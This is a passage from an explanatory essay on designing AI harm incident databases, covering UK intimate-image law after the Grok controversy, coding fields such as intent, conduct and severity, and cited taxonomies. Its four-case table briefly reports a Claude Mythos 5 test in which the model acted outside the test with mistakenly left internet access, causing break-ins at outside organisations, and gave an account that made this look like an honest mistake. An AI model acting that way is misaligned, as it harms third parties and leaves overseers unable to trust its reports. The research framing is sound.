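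The user's aim is the easiest to infer, but it might be harassment, arousal or a joke. The developer presumably wanted a popular product. The platform didn't choose any particular picture. An intent-based offence would cover some users and probably neither company.

Even the basic sharing offence fits badly. It requires a person to share the image intentionally, and the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* doesn't treat the provider of an internet service as sharing the images that others share through it. If a chatbot's account posts the picture, it is debatable whether any person has shared it. The offence of *requesting* an image avoids this problem because the user commits it by asking. Parliament had passed that offence the previous summer, but it was not yet in force in January. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the Grok controversy prompted the government to act.

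British law now applies a different test to each party:

| Party | Rule | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| User | Offences of creating or requesting an image, since February 2026 | Consent, and whether the user reasonably believed in it |
| Developer or supplier | Offence of making or supplying a generator of intimate images, since June 2026 | What a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for, and what the developer did to prevent misuse |
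| Managers of the company | Liability for the company's generator offence | Whether they consented to it or connived in it |
| Platform | Duties under the Online Safety Act | Whether it took adequate steps against illegal content |

For the generator offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating fake intimate images. It doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to make abusive images. The defendant has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Among the four grades of fault, the offence is closer to negligence than to purpose.

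The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, defends putting that burden on the developer because a company knows what safeguards it built and can produce the evidence, whereas requiring prosecutors to prove that it had none would make the offence much harder to use. The argument is good for large companies with records of their testing, but the burden is harder on a hobbyist who releases a general image model and can't control what other people do with it.

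A "nudify" app clearly meets the reasonable-person test. A general chatbot is a harder case, because most people use it for other things. The phrase "all the circumstances" might let a court consider how the company advertised its image tools and what it did once it knew about the abuse. If so, a developer could comply with the law at launch and violate it a month later without changing the software.

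Regulators had a similar problem in deciding whom to pursue. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, initially assessed that Grok's images could amount to intimate image abuse. Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator opened investigations into X, but JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes that Ofcom couldn't investigate xAI. In April, UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the new Act would require AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, and platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report.

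American law offered less protection in January. The Take It Down Act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Its criminal offence applies to whoever "knowingly" publishes the image, which raises the same question about a picture that a chatbot posts.

The British penalties suggest that Parliament now considers making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images the most serious conduct. The maker or supplier faces up to three years in prison, while a user who creates such an image faces up to six months, whatever the motive. Motive could increase the user's punishment only if the user also shares the image or threatens to.

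## Building a scheme that records both

A criminal offence specifies the facts that matter to one decision, but an incident database has to inform several decisions. It should record the output and the intent in separate fields, and leave out anything nobody will use.

### Start with the decisions

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a workable procedure for designing a scheme. The designers look through the available records, decide what they want to learn, define their terms and adapt the structure to fit. They write all of this down, with examples of difficult cases, then test the scheme on real records, revise it and repeat.

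Checking what the records contain before defining categories prevents wasted effort. For tangible harms such as injuries, Hoffmann and Frase's coders separate harm that happened from harm that nearly happened or might happen. They gave up this distinction for intangible harms such as discrimination, because news reports often lacked the detail to support it.

The designer should then write beside each field a decision that it will inform:

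| Field | What the coder records | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | How someone made the output | Whether to attach an AI label |
| Content | What the output shows, says or enables, and whether it is presented as real | Whether to restrict or remove it, or warn people about it |
| Actor | A separate entry for each party that made, ordered, supplied or spread it | Whom to investigate or hold responsible |
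| Conduct | What each party did apart from making the output | Which checks on accounts, networks or access to strengthen |
| Intent | Each party's immediate aim | Whether to deter someone or correct a mistake |
| Harm | Who suffered what, and whether it happened or only threatened to | Whom to help |
| Severity | How bad the harm was, on a stated scale | What to deal with first |

Conduct is easily left out of the record unless it has its own field, because neither classification covers it. For example, the false caller ID in the New Hampshire robocall was neither a property of the recording nor an aim.

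The designer also has to decide which cases to include. Hoffmann and Frase count only harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. They exclude a driverless metro train that crashed in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. This is a good rule for counting AI harms, but it would exclude the looped video of President Biden. Researchers who want to know whether using AI makes a fake more harmful need cheapfakes for comparison, so they should include them and code them as made without AI.

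### Unknowns, evidence and the order of coding

Coders need two labels for missing facts, "not yet known" and "cannot be known". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between facts that an editor can't get and facts that nobody can recover, for example because someone destroyed a system's logs. The name of the man behind the robocall was not yet known for about a month, and his further purpose may be impossible to recover. A coder who enters "not yet known" should set a date to look again, while one who enters "cannot be known" saves the next coder from repeating the search.

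Each record should include the evidence for its intent code. Paeth and colleagues describe how coders do this for technical causes when they use the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. The coders store the relevant passage, their reason for choosing the code, and whether the fact is "known" or only "potential", so a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the code without starting again. In the robocall's record, the immediate aim would be "known" and both accounts of the further purpose would be "potential".

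Coders should score severity before intent, with a different person doing each if possible. The first coder locks the severity score before anyone fills in the intent field. If new facts about the damage emerge, the coder can change the score but should log the reason. A team with a single coder can score a whole batch for severity and return to it for intent a few weeks later. This keeps the two judgments less separate, because the coder will probably remember the worst cases.

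### The tool's purpose and the user's aim

The November 2026 codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues already separates many of these fields: who provided the AI system, who deployed it, who suffered, what kind of harm resulted, what the system was for, and whether the harmful use fitted that purpose. They applied it to 9,001 incidents and could compare 1,901 of them with company filings.

The codebook warns coders not to copy the purpose from existing databases, which often record the aim of whoever misused the system. Suppose a coder entered "suppress votes" as the purpose of the voice-cloning software behind the robocall. Kramer would then appear to have used the software as its maker intended, and the data would not show the misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues instead ask what the provider presents as the system's purpose, then judge the use that led to the harm. Misuse doesn't depend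 on whether the system worked, so a fraudster who gets a perfect voice clone has still misused the software.

Misuse in this sense is different from bad intent. Someone who uses a "nudify" app to humiliate a classmate is using it for its apparent purpose, so under the codebook's rules the case counts as intended use. A scheme that needs to identify malicious users therefore also needs a field for the user's aim. This codebook captures aims only partly, through its risk types.

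Their agreement figures also show that the deployer of a system is harder to identify than the provider. Two language models had a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 on who provided the system and 0.66 to 0.84 on who deployed it.

### Following harm from party to party

A record often needs room for more than one actor and one victim. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) builds a taxonomy from 35 incidents involving synthetic speech. It connects the responsible party's intent with how each affected party was exposed. Someone can be the subject of a speech generator (because it copies their voice), interact with it, suffer because of it, or be excluded from it.

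In one incident, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report false emergencies and send police to schools, hospitals and people's homes. The officers believed the voices and put people who had never heard them at risk of injury. The officers were therefore both victims of deception and the direct cause of any harm, and a coder can record both roles only if each party has its own entry.

The different routes to harm suggest different countermeasures. A product review might prevent a legitimate company from causing harm with a new voice feature. For anonymous culprits, Hutiri and colleagues suggest making cloning harder, for example by releasing models with only one default voice. Voice actors whose old contracts let companies train AI on their recordings may have to confront those companies together.

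The taxonomy is weaker where it combines intent with harm. Its consumer fraud pattern describes people who use speech generators to steal and cause financial loss. But in both incidents behind this pattern, journalists cloned their own voices to expose weak voice authentication, and nobody lost money. With separate fields for intent and harm, a coder could enter a demonstration as the aim and fraud as the threatened harm. Hutiri and colleagues also don't assign intent to AI systems, so their scheme would have to trace the Claude incidents entirely to Anthropic's decisions.

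### Turning records into rates

Even a well-coded collection doesn't show whether a harm is becoming more likely, because the number of records also depends on how many people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues address this with a fixed question format called SORT, for Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe. An analyst asks how many risk events occur in a given period among subjects who have a particular opportunity to be harmed.

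In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the subjects are conversations with US users, the opportunity arises when the user seeks support, and the risk event is a harmful response. They estimate that harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which one could have occurred rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Both estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own products. If the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the method requires the analyst to give no estimate.

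SORT does not include intent, and adding it makes the rate much harder to calculate. An analyst who asks how often AI-enabled attacks succeed needs to know how many attacks there were, including failures that nobody reported. For voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend only by dividing by everyone at risk instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, and they call this a weak denominator. It is usually better to sort harmful events by intent and define exposure by something countable, such as users or calls.

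### Testing the draft

Before coding the whole collection, at least two people should independently code a pilot sample and calculate kappa for each field. A sample of 100 records gives only a rough estimate. For example, a kappa of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.67, and halving the width of that interval would take 400 records.

Disagreements between coders show which definitions need work. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football match at which an AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A codebook can settle such cases by defining the smallest harm that counts. But Paeth and colleagues report that repeated revision reduces disagreement between coders without eliminating it. If agreement on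 intent is still poor after two or three rounds, merging some of the categories makes more sense than continuing to rewrite them.

The pilot can also show whether each field is useful. The designer gives the database's users some records with one field hidden, asks what they would do, then reveals the field and asks again. The field is worth keeping if

*d* × *b* > *c*,

where *d* is the share of records in which it changes the decision, *b* is the average benefit of such a change, and *c* is the cost of coding the field for one record. If intent costs $5 a record to code and changes 2% of decisions, each change has to be worth more than $250.

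A field that changes no decision in a sample of 100 records could still change decisions in up to about 3% of the full collection. That is a reason to keep the field if one of those decisions could prevent a disaster. Otherwise the designer should drop it, even if it is interesting.

### Four cases in one scheme

This table applies the scheme to four cases, including the Claude incident that worried Anthropic most. Severity runs from 0 to 3, where 0 means no harm, 1 means limited harm that is easily put right, 2 means serious harm to particular people or organisations, and 3 means death or lasting harm to many people.

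| Field | New Hampshire robocall | Looped Biden video | Haifa video | Claude Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI-generated voice, except the last sentence | Real footage, edited without AI | AI-generated | AI-generated code |
| Content | The president's voice, with misleading advice about voting | A real person, apparently touching his granddaughter inappropriately | Wrecked buildings, presented as live news | A malicious software package |
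| Actor | The consultant, the man who made the recording and the firms that sent it | A Facebook user | Whoever ran the page | The model, and Anthropic as the operator |
| Conduct | Falsified the caller ID | Nothing suspicious reported | Posed as a news outlet; linked accounts broke platform rules | The model acted outside the test; Anthropic had left it with internet access by mistake |
| Immediate aim | Make voters think Biden wanted them to skip the primary | Probably to discredit Biden | Probably to pass the footage off as real | Find the secret text |
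| Harm | Interference with voting; no lost votes shown | Threat to a reputation | Misleading the public during a war | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| Severity | 1 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 2 |
| Most useful field | Conduct: authenticate caller ID and check customers | Content: label misleading edits, whatever the method | Conduct: investigate the page | Conduct: isolate tests from the internet |
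| Most misleading field | Intent: the dispute over the further purpose doesn't change the remedy | Origin: the lack of AI put the video outside Meta's rule | Origin: nobody had disclosed the use of AI, so a label that relied on disclosure would not have appeared | Intent: the model's own account made the incident look like an honest mistake |

Conduct was the most useful field in three of the four cases, ahead of the output and aim fields. It may seem more useful here than it would in a typical record, because investigators had obtained call records, account data and test logs. A coder working from one news story will often have to leave the conduct field blank.

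Which field misleads also depends on the reader. The robocall's origin would not help a telephone company much, but a voice-cloning company would need to know it first. The severity scores are debatable too. Another coder could reasonably give the robocall a 2, because a court awarded three voters $7,500 each.

### What the extra fields cost

Even these well-documented cases have gaps, and the more fields a scheme has, the fewer records are complete. If each of seven fields has a value in 90% of records, and the gaps are independent, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of records are complete. Coding also takes time that volunteers and small organisations often don't have. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database, it held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had codes from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 from the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy.

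The incomplete records are unlikely to be a random sample. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. Partly for this reason, malicious use made up 43% of all their incidents but 8% of those they could match to company filings, so an analyst who kept only the matched records would conclude that deliberate harm was rare.

Combining fields can also make the answers less reliable. When Mengesha and colleagues had people judge incidents about injuries from autonomous vehicles, average kappa was 0.67 for whether the subject matched the question, 0.80 for whether the risk event did, and 0.56 for whether both did. But in a similar test on chatbots, the combined figure of 0.68 fell between the two separate ones. Both tests had only three or four human raters.

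The other problem is that many combinations of codes would contain few incidents. Five origin codes, six aims, four grades of intent and four severity levels make 480 combinations. If incidents were spread evenly, a set of 9,001 would have about 19 per combination and a set of 1,901 would have about four. Real incidents cluster, so many combinations would be empty. The database can still store all four fields, but an analyst should compare only two or three at a time and decide which categories to merge before looking at the results.

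### When one axis is enough

A filter that checks millions of uploads or chatbot answers has to classify each one almost instantly, using only the information available. Content is usually the best single axis for such a filter, because guessing each user's intent would mostly add errors. The operator can still have people code a random sample of a few hundred decisions in full each month to find out whom the filter blocks by mistake and what it misses.

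A criminal charge also needs fewer fields, because the prosecutor has to prove only what the offence requires. A careful code for motive would add little for an offence that depends on consent, such as the basic English intimate-image offence. When an offence depends on intent, a database's "high confidence" code does not prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence stored with the code may help an investigator.

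Small collections are better off with one axis too. A charity with 50 reports of AI-related harm can't learn much by dividing them among dozens of combinations. It could sort them by type of harm, write a good summary of each report and keep the originals, so that someone can code the other fields if the collection grows.
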